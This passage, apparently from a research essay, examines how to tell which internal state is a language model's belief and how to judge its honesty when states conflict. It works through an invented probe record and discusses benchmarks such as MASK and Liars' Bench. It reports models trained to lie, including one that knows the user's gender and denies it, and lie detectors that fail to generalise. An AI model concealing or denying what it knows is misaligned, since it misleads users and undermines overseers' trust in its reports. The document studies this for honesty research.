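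We could look for a real compartment in such a model by choosing a claim from its training and asking about details that were in the documents but not in the tags. If the model gave those details only when the tags were present, we would train it on untagged documents that correct them, then ask again with the tags. If it still gave the old details, it would have stored that version in its weights and kept it through a correction that changed its ordinary answers.

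## Deciding which representation, if any, is the model's belief

If we had run every test so far on the invented model, we would know which readings were probe errors, which encodings affected the answers, and which answers changed together in a role-play. We would still have to decide whether any of the encodings was a belief. Philosophers disagree about what beliefs are, and their theories lead to different conclusions from the same data.

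### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network because they think the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on a language model. An economist can pay people according to how accurate their stated probabilities turn out to be, so that honest reports earn the most on average. A model cannot receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number in the network, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

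- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts are consistent, stay the same when we reword a claim, and extend to combinations of claims. If we can decode "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", we should also be able to decode the two joined by "and".
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across different subjects.
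- **Use:** the model tends to rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when working out what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well, but they don't require every belief to be true. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and can later find that the speaker is wrong about monetary policy. Similarly, the layer-24 reading of 0.92 gains support if the same probe is right about most settled facts, not from being right about sound. We could then trust the probe on a claim that the model gets wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered asking only for beliefs that are reasonable given the training text. That would be fairer to a model trained on misleading text, but it is much harder to test.

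Coherence is a standard requirement in theories of rational belief, and it also keeps a measurement from depending on how a statement is worded. Uniformity is a practical requirement. We most want to know what a model believes when we do not know the answer ourselves, and a probe can help then only if it works on subjects it was not trained on.

To test whether a model uses a representation, they imagine asking it what to take on a walk in the rain. If shifting its encoding of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the model was probably using that encoding. A model that passes this test may still be dishonest, since true beliefs would also help a deceptive model.

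All four criteria come in degrees. The better a representation does on them, the more it helps to treat it as a belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria to the residual stream and to single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard accounts of belief, models can have beliefs. One of these accounts is minimal functionalism, which roughly identifies a belief by its causal role.

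Ying and colleagues showed that a probe trained on many subjects can work in all of them even if the model also marks truth separately in each, so the probe's success is weaker evidence for uniformity than it seems. More than one encoding can also meet the criteria. If two heads both do well and disagree about a claim, we can prefer the one that does better overall, but the difference may be small.

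### Whether the criteria allow for fragments

A model can satisfy uniformity and still have fragmented beliefs. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, but it doesn't require a claim to get the same truth value in every context. A model could represent truth along one direction in every subject and still mark the claim about sound as true in ordinary conversation and false in a role-play.

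A conflict arises if the fragments use different codes. If a direction means "true" in one subject and "false" in another, Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two decoding methods. They accept that a model tracking truth this way would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also expect uniformity to become easier to achieve as methods improve. A rule that decodes simple claims at one layer and compound claims at a later one would count as uniform if it worked across subjects.

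When a role-play reverses a reading, the model may have changed its verdict, or it may have kept the verdict and reversed the code for it. In Gemma, the readings for general facts stayed roughly the same while those for chakras reversed, so the code had not reversed everywhere. It could still have reversed for chakras alone, but Gemma's answers about chakras also changed, which suggests that its verdict changed.

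Coherence is harder to reconcile with fragments. Herrmann and Levinstein require it partly so that we can understand a model as having roughly one view of the world, which a model with contradictory fragments lacks. Someone who accepts fragments would ask for coherence only within each one, as Lewis did for his mental map of Princeton. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria leave more room for changes over time, because they apply to a model at one moment and leave open how its beliefs should relate from one part of a conversation to the next.

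### Why internal readings need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current probes cannot distinguish belief from *acceptance*. Accepting a claim means treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer preparing a defence, for example, might accept that the client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide what a thinker does, cover many subjects and have to be fairly coherent, so they could also meet the four criteria. Friedman and Duede say we can tell the two apart by behaviour, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake.

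A model's answers can change with context whether its beliefs are fragmented or it is just going along with a story, so variation alone will not show which is happening. We could instead raise the stakes. After the spaceship role-play, we might tell the invented model that an engineer will follow its advice on whether to use a siren or a flashing light to warn astronauts outside a real spacecraft. If it still recommends the siren, it is probably not just going along with the story. If it recommends the light, the result is less clear, because mentioning a real engineer might have prompted it to use its ordinary view of physics.

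Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. To show it is not necessary, they imagine a speaker who usually builds sentences from remembered phrases and shortcuts, while another part of the speaker's brain contains the rules of grammar and occasionally corrects the shortcuts. A brain scan mid-sentence would find only the shortcuts, although the speaker is following the rules. To show it is not sufficient, they consider an artificial neuron that responds most strongly to an image resembling a dog's snout. The researchers supply the description "snout", but the neuron's activity needs something more to be about snouts.

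The same worry applies to a truth probe, because its labels also come from researchers. Causal tests partly answer it. If changing an encoding has all the effects that a changed verdict would have, including effects on related questions, then we have more reason than our own label to call the encoding a verdict. But these tests measure behaviour, so they also support Friedman and Duede's main point.

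In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider the case for internal representations in language models strong, arguing that the models meet five conditions that leading philosophical theories place on representation. But nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. They find the evidence for these dispositions suggestive, especially the evidence from games, but inconclusive.

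A state can also guide one kind of behaviour while conflicting with knowledge stored in the model. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines when models retract their own wrong answers. Probes showed that models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and those they retracted as incorrect, even when this did not match the facts. Steering that representation changed whether they retracted an answer. Models generally did not retract wrong answers, even when they had the knowledge needed to recognise the mistake. The probed state therefore meets the criterion of use for retractions, but the stored knowledge might meet it better for other questions, so a claim that a model uses a representation should specify what it is used for.

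### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Beckmann and Butlin describe the view of the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman as *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The attributed beliefs should also be coherent and fairly simple. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that on this kind of view belief requires no internal correlate, only patterns in a system's overall behaviour. The two probe readings would then be at most clues to what the model will do next.

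One point in favour of inferring beliefs from behaviour is that people explained one another by beliefs and desires long before anyone could examine a brain. This is harder with language models because we have to work out their beliefs and goals together. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, whose basic drives we can usually guess, so we can infer something about their beliefs from what they do. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. When a model that only produces text asserts a claim and then its opposite, there may be no further action to show which one it believes.

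An interpretationist can reply by giving the model decisions to make. Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions from a single estimate, assuming little more than that a stronger belief makes the matching action more likely. Models that edit files and run code also provide far more behaviour to interpret than the chatbots Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind in 2024. This evidence helps with ordinary inconsistency but not with a model that keeps up a pretence in every test, because the belief it pretends to hold would predict its behaviour as well as the one it actually holds.

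### Belief within a fragment

If no single set of beliefs predicts what a model does, we could attribute a different set to it for each kind of situation. We could then predict, for example, that the model will use one view of sound in a role-play and another in a physics lesson, and each view can be coherent by itself.

The danger of appealing to fragments is that we could explain any contradiction by inventing another fragment, until each sentence had its own. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an isolated "belief" that fits with no others is not a belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein note when defending coherence. The four tests for a fragment mostly prevent us from inventing fragments this freely, because they require a body of related claims and a cue that we can name in advance.

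This position is compatible with looking inside the network. If an encoding guided the model's answers only in role-plays and met all four criteria there, we would attribute the belief to the model during role-plays, without deciding which fragment is its real view.

### Whose belief it is

When one person says it is raining and another says it is not, neither has contradictory beliefs. A model's conflicting answers might similarly belong to different believers. The question of which entity, if any, has the beliefs is called the *individuation problem*, and Beckmann and Butlin compare several answers to it.

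One candidate for the holder of the beliefs is the model itself, identified by its design and weights. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it for three reasons: a model in this sense is abstract, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much to fit one set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one step of a conversation and another in Texas the next, while a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

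The remaining candidate for the believer is the instance, but Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation's *thread*, which continues even if the company switches to another model partway through. He uses the term "quasi-beliefs" so that he can discuss these states without first settling whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin favour the instance over the thread. They also add two candidates, which are roughly a persona within one conversation and a persona that the same model adopts in many conversations.

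The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing lasts long enough to be the believer. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights carry over from one forward pass to the next, so the lasting character we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads also carry over what the network computed at earlier tokens, which is much richer than the words alone. Birch could answer that the same weights would produce all of this again from the transcript. The dispute would then be about whether such causal links are enough for one mind to persist, even if they add no information. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) also argues against the view that characters are only projections by the user.

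Dividing a model into several believers can make contradictions disappear too easily. If we ask the direct question, the astronaut question and the question in another language in three separate conversations, three instances answer, and none of them contradicts itself. Goldstein and Lederman's approach helps because they want to avoid dividing the system more finely than good predictions require. We can also ask all the questions in one conversation, so that one instance answers them all. Dividing by instance can't separate the layer-8 probe, the layer-24 probe and the direct answer, because all three come from one forward pass.

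Representing someone's belief is also different from having it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give the example of telling a model that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. A model playing an astronaut who hears explosions might likewise keep the astronaut's view separate from the facts. We could attribute the belief to the character only if we accepted that the character is a believer. Attributing it to the instance would require evidence that the instance does more than represent the character's view.

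### Whether there is any belief to find

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model by itself does not really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Shanahan and colleagues later described models as able to role-play a wide range of characters. Beckmann and Butlin note that one could therefore deny that there is any believer, since the model is too unlike an individual agent and the characters are fleeting products of role-play.

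Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's first argument confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but we came to track the truth about many things. A network trained to predict text might likewise track the truth because this improves its predictions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs to chatbots, at least as a starting point, because belief, unlike consciousness, can be understood as a fairly undemanding state. Evidence can overturn this starting point. If a chatbot's answers changed with every rewording of a question, that would be a reason to give it up.

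*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) grants that models represent the world but questions whether any of those representations is a belief. Beliefs are supposed to be true. If you believe you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you are not, something is wrong with your belief, but nothing would be wrong with only imagining it. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help it predict text, so nothing is wrong with a false state that improves the predictions. Such a state is therefore not a belief, even if it is part of a detailed model of the world.

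Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can change this. When people reward truthful answers, the internal states that produce those answers can acquire truth as their purpose and become beliefs. They concede that the reward may instead track what the raters think is true. By their argument, whether a model lacks beliefs depends on how it was trained, and the case that it does is much weaker for an assistant than for a base model.

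### Whether a model ought to be coherent

The same reasoning applies to contradictions. People's beliefs should not contradict each other because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. A base model, however, learns from text full of contradictions, and reproducing them may be what it is supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms apply to models trained for truthfulness but generally not to base models.

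They measure a model's *credence*, its degree of belief in a claim, with the same kind of score as the direct question's 0.95, but they also count replies such as "sure" as agreement. This score doesn't force the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, as coherence requires. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever claim is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 either way. So if a model's credences are meant to be accurate, there is a reason for them to be coherent that doesn't depend on which claim is true.

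A contradiction in an assistant is hard to interpret because pre-training rewarded the model for matching inconsistent text, while post-training rewarded it for truthfulness. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers report training a model from scratch on partly synthetic text with a measurable amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities seemed to track that incoherence. The researchers take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective, but we would expect the same result from a model that was simply learning its data well.

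Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that beliefs can fail to meet, so on their approach a model with two contradictory representations has two faulty beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as part of what makes a representation belief-like, so the contradiction is a reason to doubt that the representations are beliefs.

### Five verdicts on the invented record

The record gives six probabilities for "Sound cannot travel through a vacuum": 0.95 for the direct question, 0.40 for the astronaut task, 0.15 for the probe at layer 8, 0.92 for the probe at layer 24, 0.20 after the role-play, and 0.60 in another language.

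| Position | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The belief is the encoding that best meets the criteria | The model believes the claim if layer 24 does best, though the 0.40 counts against the use of that encoding |
| The belief is whatever best predicts behaviour | One belief does not fit all four answers, so we need more of them, and the probes do not count |
| Belief is relative to a fragment | The model believes the claim when asked directly, and perhaps the opposite after the role-play |
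| The answers have different bearers | The ordinary instance believes the claim, and the later instance or its character perhaps believes the opposite |
| No belief is present | The 0.95 is a line for the assistant character and the 0.20 a line for another character |

The positions differ most over the role-play. Under the first position, we would repeat the layer-24 reading during the role-play. If it fell to 0.25 and still met the criteria, the belief would have changed with the context. If it stayed at 0.92, the model would be saying something it did not believe. An interpretationist would instead look at further behaviour, such as the advice to the engineer.

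Those who accept fragments also disagree about what a fragmented model believes. Suppose the role-play does bring up an organised view on which sound travels through space. By Lewis's first standard, the model believes that sound travels through space and also believes that it doesn't, but it doesn't believe both together. By his stricter standard, it believes neither. Elga and Rayo would first ask how much of the model's behaviour fits each belief, and might conclude that there is no good yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes that sound travels through space.

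One believer with two fragments would produce the same six readings as two believers with one view each. The two descriptions differ when a single conversation switches back and forth between the assistant and the character. If the instance is the believer, it now holds both views and we need fragments to describe it, whereas if each persona is a believer, the conversation alternates between two believers. None of the recorded readings supports one description over the other, so a report should state whether it treats the instance or the persona as the believer.

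### An order for deciding

We can make progress without choosing a theory by ruling out the explanations that assume the least. An interpretationist can skip the first two steps below, which concern internal readings. Someone who denies that models have beliefs can treat the result as a description of how the model organises its answers. Both the record and the follow-up results are invented.

1. **Discard probe artefacts.** We give the layer-8 probe other true sentences containing "cannot", and it scores nearly all of them as false. Its reading of 0.15 therefore tells us about the probe's handling of negation, and we drop it. The layer-24 probe passes the same check.

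2. **Discard unused intermediate states.** We replace the layer-24 encoding with one from a prompt in which the claim is false. The direct answer and the astronaut answer both change as they should, so we keep the encoding. If the layer-8 reading had survived the first step but only helped to produce the later verdict, we would drop it here.

3. **Test for one latent belief.** We collect the same kinds of answer for several hundred claims and ask whether one number per claim predicts them all. It does for the direct questions, the tasks and the questions in the other language. The 0.40 turns out to reflect a high threshold, since the model favours "No" in the astronaut task only when its estimate is above about 0.97. Answers in the other language follow the same estimate with more noise. We therefore attribute one belief to the model in all three settings, but the role-play answers do not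 fit it.

4. **Test for fragments tied to a cue.** The role-play lowers the reading each time we replay it. Answers about alarms and bells in a vacuum change with it, and all of them return to normal when the role-play ends. We report a second fragment and name its cue. If the model also recommends the siren to the engineer, we have some reason to call the fragment a belief, and otherwise we leave open whether the model only accepts the claim for the story.

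5. **Otherwise, report that the belief is indeterminate.** Suppose instead that the role-play answers had varied with every small change of wording, with no pattern among related claims. We would have found neither one belief nor two, and more measurements might not help. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that our concepts of mind have no determinate application to systems so unlike existing minds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a milder point about people, whose beliefs can often be described by several slightly different propositions with no fact about which is exactly right.

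"Indeterminate" does not mean the model is unsure. As with Elga and Rayo's witness, an average of the readings (here about 0.54) may describe a state the model was never in, so the report should give the separate readings and the conditions that produced them.

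## Judging honesty when internal states disagree

Suppose a user asks the invented model, after its long role-play, whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and it answers yes. This answer matches the view that guides the model in the role-play but contradicts the one that guides it elsewhere. If honesty means saying what one believes, the answer was honest relative to the first view but not the second.

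The same problem arises for people. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, sets out the usual philosophical account of sincerity, defended by John Searle and others, on which a statement is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses. For an assertion, that state is belief. Lewis's mistake about Princeton shows how this account fails for a divided speaker. By his looser standard, on which one fragment is enough for belief, he could sincerely tell one visitor that Nassau Street ran east–west and another that it ran north–south. By his stricter standard, neither statement would be sincere, although he would not be trying to mislead anyone.

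### Four standards and where they fail

When a speaker's internal states disagree, we could judge their honesty by the state that is active when they speak. This fits the idea that liars know at the time that what they say is false, but it is too lenient towards speakers who control which state is active. For example, a car dealer who knows that a car's brakes are faulty might reread an old inspection report before each customer arrives, until the fault no longer comes to mind. When the dealer then says that the brakes are fine, the statement matches the active state, but we would still call it dishonest. A company could do something similar by giving a model a persona that treats the company's products as faultless.

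We often judge people's honesty by whether their words match the beliefs they act on. This test would wrongly count Egan's chess player, Ron, as dishonest, because he sincerely gives bad advice that contradicts his own good moves.

Another possibility is to judge honesty by the view the speaker would settle on after thinking the matter through. Lewis eventually decided that the street ran northeast–southwest, so this standard would count his earlier statements that it ran east–west as dishonest, although he was only mistaken. It would also count him as honest if he had tried to trick a visitor by saying "northeast–southwest" when he thought that was false.

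We could also require the speaker to disclose the conflict. The model might say, "I would normally say that sound can't travel through a vacuum, but in this conversation I've been answering as if it can." This avoids choosing between the two states, but a speaker who has not noticed the conflict can't fairly be expected to disclose it. Some of Sommer and Lombrozo's participants were not being dishonest when they contradicted themselves about whales and hair, and they may not have noticed the contradiction until they saw their answers side by side.

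We can use different standards of honesty for different purposes. Eriksson thinks that "sincerity" covers several ideas, each suited to a different purpose. For language models, the active state seems the best basis for an accusation of lying, because the accusation implies that the model knew better at the time. The view the model would reach on reflection is more useful for deciding whether to rely on what it says. Disclosing the conflict is a reasonable training goal, at least where the model can detect it. The model's behavior is mainly evidence of which states it has.

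### Speakers who are wrong about their own minds

Eriksson describes two cases that count against the usual account. Michael wrongly thinks he likes cherries. When asked, he says "Cherries, yummy" and seems sincere, although he doesn't like them. Sara wants to sabotage an ice-cream factory that admits only people who like vanilla. She thinks she dislikes vanilla and pretends to like it to get in, so she seems insincere even though she does in fact like it.

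Ridge (2006), in *Sincerity and Expressivism*, proposes that speakers are sincere if and only if they believe they have the state of mind that they believe their words express. This account gives the intuitive verdict on both Michael and Sara. Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that there are also counterexamples to accounts based on what speakers believe about their own beliefs and to accounts based on what speakers assent to.

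Ridge's account applies to a model only if the model has a fairly stable view of its own states, and some models may not. Cooney asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about itself, and on 17–27% of them, depending on the dataset, it confessed to hidden goals or other behaviours that nobody had trained into it. If the model believed these confessions, they were sincere by Ridge's standard. But they could also be noise that doesn't reflect any view the model has of itself.

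Self-deception is the closest human parallel to a speaker with two conflicting states. *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* explains why the idea seems paradoxical. A deceiver normally knows the truth and causes someone else to believe the opposite, so a self-deceiver would have to know the truth and believe the opposite at the same time. Fragmentation makes this less puzzling, since one fragment could contain the truth and another the comforting falsehood. But a self-deceived person usually has a motive for keeping the truth out of mind, whereas a model's conflict may come only from its training text or its prompt. A conflict alone therefore doesn't show that a model is deceiving itself.

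A hidden state may sometimes determine whether a statement is sincere. *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* (Unnsteinsson, 2023) describes someone who firmly believes that a friend should get a golden bathtub for her birthday but is too ashamed to admit it, even privately. This person says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and thinks it is only a suggestion. Unnsteinsson argues that the remark expresses the hidden belief and that its sincerity depends on that belief. The argument works only because the sentence fits both attitudes. Unnsteinsson says it would not apply to someone who asserts a claim while believing the opposite, so it does not support treating a probe reading that contradicts a model's statement as what the model really meant.

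Eriksson's own account of sincerity as a virtue in communication also considers the effect on the listener. It sets four conditions. Sincere speakers believe they have the attitude they express, want the listener to recognise it, do not want the listener to infer some other attitude that they think they lack, and have good grounds for expressing the one they do. The third condition rules out St Athanasius's reply of "Not far away" when persecutors who did not recognise him asked where Athanasius was. The fourth rules out a man who repeats a promise he has broken many times, even if he means it at that moment. This condition is the most useful of the four for divided speakers. A model that has contradicted itself several times in a conversation has poor grounds for then stating one answer with full confidence, whichever state is active.

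Some statements are not meant to convey the speaker's beliefs. Eriksson discusses an example from Moran's *Problems of sincerity* (2005) in which a student in an oral exam repeats a lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War without being convinced by it. Moran calls the student insincere. Eriksson replies that sincerity is hardly at issue, because the exam tests whether the student understood the lectures. Eriksson's view seems right for a model that answers from a document on request or plays a character in an agreed story. It no longer applies once the user asks a real question and expects a sincere answer.

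### How MASK decides what a model believes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief, with the intention that someone else should accept it. Their 1,500 examples each concern a factual claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates pressure to state something false, for example by having it write publicity for a client. The prompts avoid offering new evidence, which might give the model a reason to change its mind.
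2. They ask about the claim neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. Another language model works out which position each reply takes, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers.

If the model's neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as its belief and count a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. They skip the neutral questions when the prompt supplies the facts. They rely on scenarios designed to include an intention to deceive, rather than checking for one in each reply. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic verdicts matched the human ones 86.4% of the time.

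If the neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records "no belief", and whatever the model says under pressure does not count as a lie. This makes sense as a definition, but it affects the headline honesty score, which is 100% minus the percentage of lies. The last column below is calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Honesty score | Lies as a share of honest and lying answers |
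|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |

Llama has the best score of the three, although it lied about as often as it was honest. Its score is high because most of its answers were classified as neither honest nor lies.

This complicates the main finding that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. It disappeared on a stricter measure that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. The evidence that larger models are no more honest is therefore stronger than the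 evidence that they are less honest.

MASK's consistency check would miss a fragment that role-play brings up. The neutral questions all come with the same plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a model could answer them all from its ordinary view and still use another view under pressure. After the role-play, MASK would count the invented model as lying even if its ordinary view of sound had no influence on what it said.

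After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues also asked it whether it had told the truth, using a prompt designed to take it out of its role. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the model rejected many of its earlier statements once the pressure was gone. But the result cannot show what the model believed when it made those statements, because leaving the role could have brought back its ordinary beliefs and led it to judge the statements false.

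### Whether the model must know better at the time

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests lie detectors on both models told to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney includes it among studies that count a false statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney's own definition requires the model to know, in the context where it makes the statement, that it is lying.

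The choice of definition affects how we interpret a lie detector's results. Suppose a probe finds no sign of lying when the invented model says after the role-play that sound can travel through a vacuum. By the Liars' Bench definition, the detector has missed a lie, because the model gives the correct answer in ordinary conversation. By Cooney's definition, the detector may be right. Detectors performed near chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings, and some of these apparent failures could be cases in which the model had no contrary belief active.

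Cooney reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and, for most families, found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex.

One of Cooney's own models is a much clearer case of lying. It believes that the user is a woman but has learned to hide this. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asks directly, it writes in its reasoning that it knows her gender and should deny this, then tells her that it has no such information. The denial contradicts both the state active in its reasoning and the one that guides its translations, and it conceals the conflict. Models of this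 type used the hidden belief in 60–78% of new tasks where they could, substantially more reliably than the comparable model from Liars' Bench.

### Asserting a claim while denying belief in it

A speaker who disclosed a conflict between internal states might have to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence can be true but is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. A model that understands why the sentence is odd therefore understands something about the link between assertion and belief.

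Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with 200 everyday claims and 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They asked whether it made sense for a person called Robin to say each of three sentences:

- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

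Nearly all the models ranked Moore's sentence between the ordinary sentence and the contradiction, as people do. Rewording it did not generally make it more acceptable, so the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, while acceptance of the ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15.

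The researchers then tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about what Robin believed. They described 12 situations and had the models rate how likely she was to say various sentences in each. Separately, they gave the models a sentence Robin might say and asked which situations she might be in. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, like someone on a glass walkway who has seen the safety inspection but still expects the floor to give way. The models generally predicted that she would say what she believed, even against her evidence. Most predicted that she would not say Moore's sentence in this situation. But when given the sentence first, they often included this situation among those she might be in.

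Reasoning made these mismatches more common. After ruling out Moore's sentence in a situation, a model later accepted that situation as an explanation of the sentence 2–34% of the time without reasoning and 27–58% of the time with it, depending on the model family. When the sentence came without a context, 70% of the reasoning texts rejected it by applying a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief. None started from Robin's evidence and beliefs and worked out what she could properly assert. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the mismatched ratings also suggest that it was not reasoning about Robin consistently.

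The study tests how models judge someone else's speech, so it does not show whether their own assertions match their beliefs. But in the walkway case, where Moore's sentence would accurately report a divided mind, Claude Haiku mentioned the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time. A model that applied the rule this rigidly to its own speech might avoid statements that would reveal an internal conflict.

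### Lies, errors, confabulation and missing access

A model can give a false answer for several reasons, only one of which is dishonesty. In a lie, the model represents the claim as false but presents it as true. In an error, it represents the false claim as true. In confabulation, it produces a plausible answer or explanation without having the information to support it. Liu and colleagues used "confabulation" more narrowly, for confident wrong answers on which a probe was unsure. In a failure of access, the model has stored the right answer but cannot retrieve it in that setting.

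We can often tell lies, errors, failures of access and confabulations apart by asking further questions. Removing the reason to lie should change the answer if the model was lying, but not if it was mistaken. Time to reason or a helpful cue should correct many failures of access, as it did for Calderon and colleagues. A confabulated fact is likely to vary when we repeat the question, in which case MASK would record no belief. These tests are less reliable when the model's beliefs are fragmented, because removing the pressure also changes the situation and may bring out a different fragment.

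Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, describe a clear example of possible confabulation. They prompted models with example multiple-choice questions in which a star marked the right option. When they then starred a wrong option, the models often chose it and gave reasons based on the subject of the question, without mentioning the star. These explanations are false, but they are lies only if the part of the computation that writes them has access to information about the star's effect on the choice.

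Hopkins and colleagues tried to train Gemma 3 models to admit their lies by training them to answer "Did you lie?" on about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including some from MASK. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking an untrained model. The models may have learned to recognise the style of each setting. Some labels were also doubtful, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information.

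A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without this training. But models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves. A capable model can spot many lies by comparing a statement with the rest of the conversation, so the high score does not show that Qwen3-235B was reporting an internal state.

Training a model to report conflicts would face a similar difficulty. If the model has no access to one of the conflicting states, rewarding it for mentioning the conflict can only teach it to guess when people expect a confession. Cooney suggests rewarding confessions as one way to improve lie detection, but Llama's false confessions show why such training would also have to penalise untrue admissions.

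### Verdicts on three pairs of readings

In the follow-up results imagined earlier, the layer-8 reading was a probe artefact and the astronaut answer reflected a shifted threshold. The model would then have no second state to misreport in either case, and its direct answer would be honest by all four standards. To see where the standards differ, suppose instead that the conflicts are real:

- Layer 8 encodes the claim as false, but this encoding affects none of the model's answers.
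- A separate view, on which sound travels through space, guides the answer about the astronauts.
- The role-play brings up a similar view and lowers the layer-24 reading to 0.25.
- Whenever the model reasons at length about the physics, it concludes that sound cannot travel through a vacuum.

| Statement | Conflicting reading | Active state | State guiding action | View after reflection | Disclosure |
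|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: sound cannot travel through a vacuum | Layer-8 probe, 0.15 | Honest | Honest | Honest | Nothing the model could disclose |
| Direct answer: sound cannot travel through a vacuum | Astronaut task, 0.40 | Honest | Dishonest | Honest | Required if the model can notice the conflict |
| Answer after the role-play: sound can travel through a vacuum | Direct question, 0.95 | Honest | Honest if the model also recommends the siren | Dishonest | Required if the question is a real one |

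The layer-8 encoding is not evidence that the direct answer was dishonest, because it did not produce the answer, it does not guide anything else, and we have no reason to think the model could report it. A low probe reading alone is therefore a poor reason to accuse a model of lying.

The astronaut task reveals a real inconsistency, but calling the direct answer dishonest would repeat the mistake about Ron. We could ask the model both questions in one conversation and then ask whether its answers are consistent. If it identifies the conflict but keeps giving each answer without mentioning it, it has failed to disclose something it could have disclosed.

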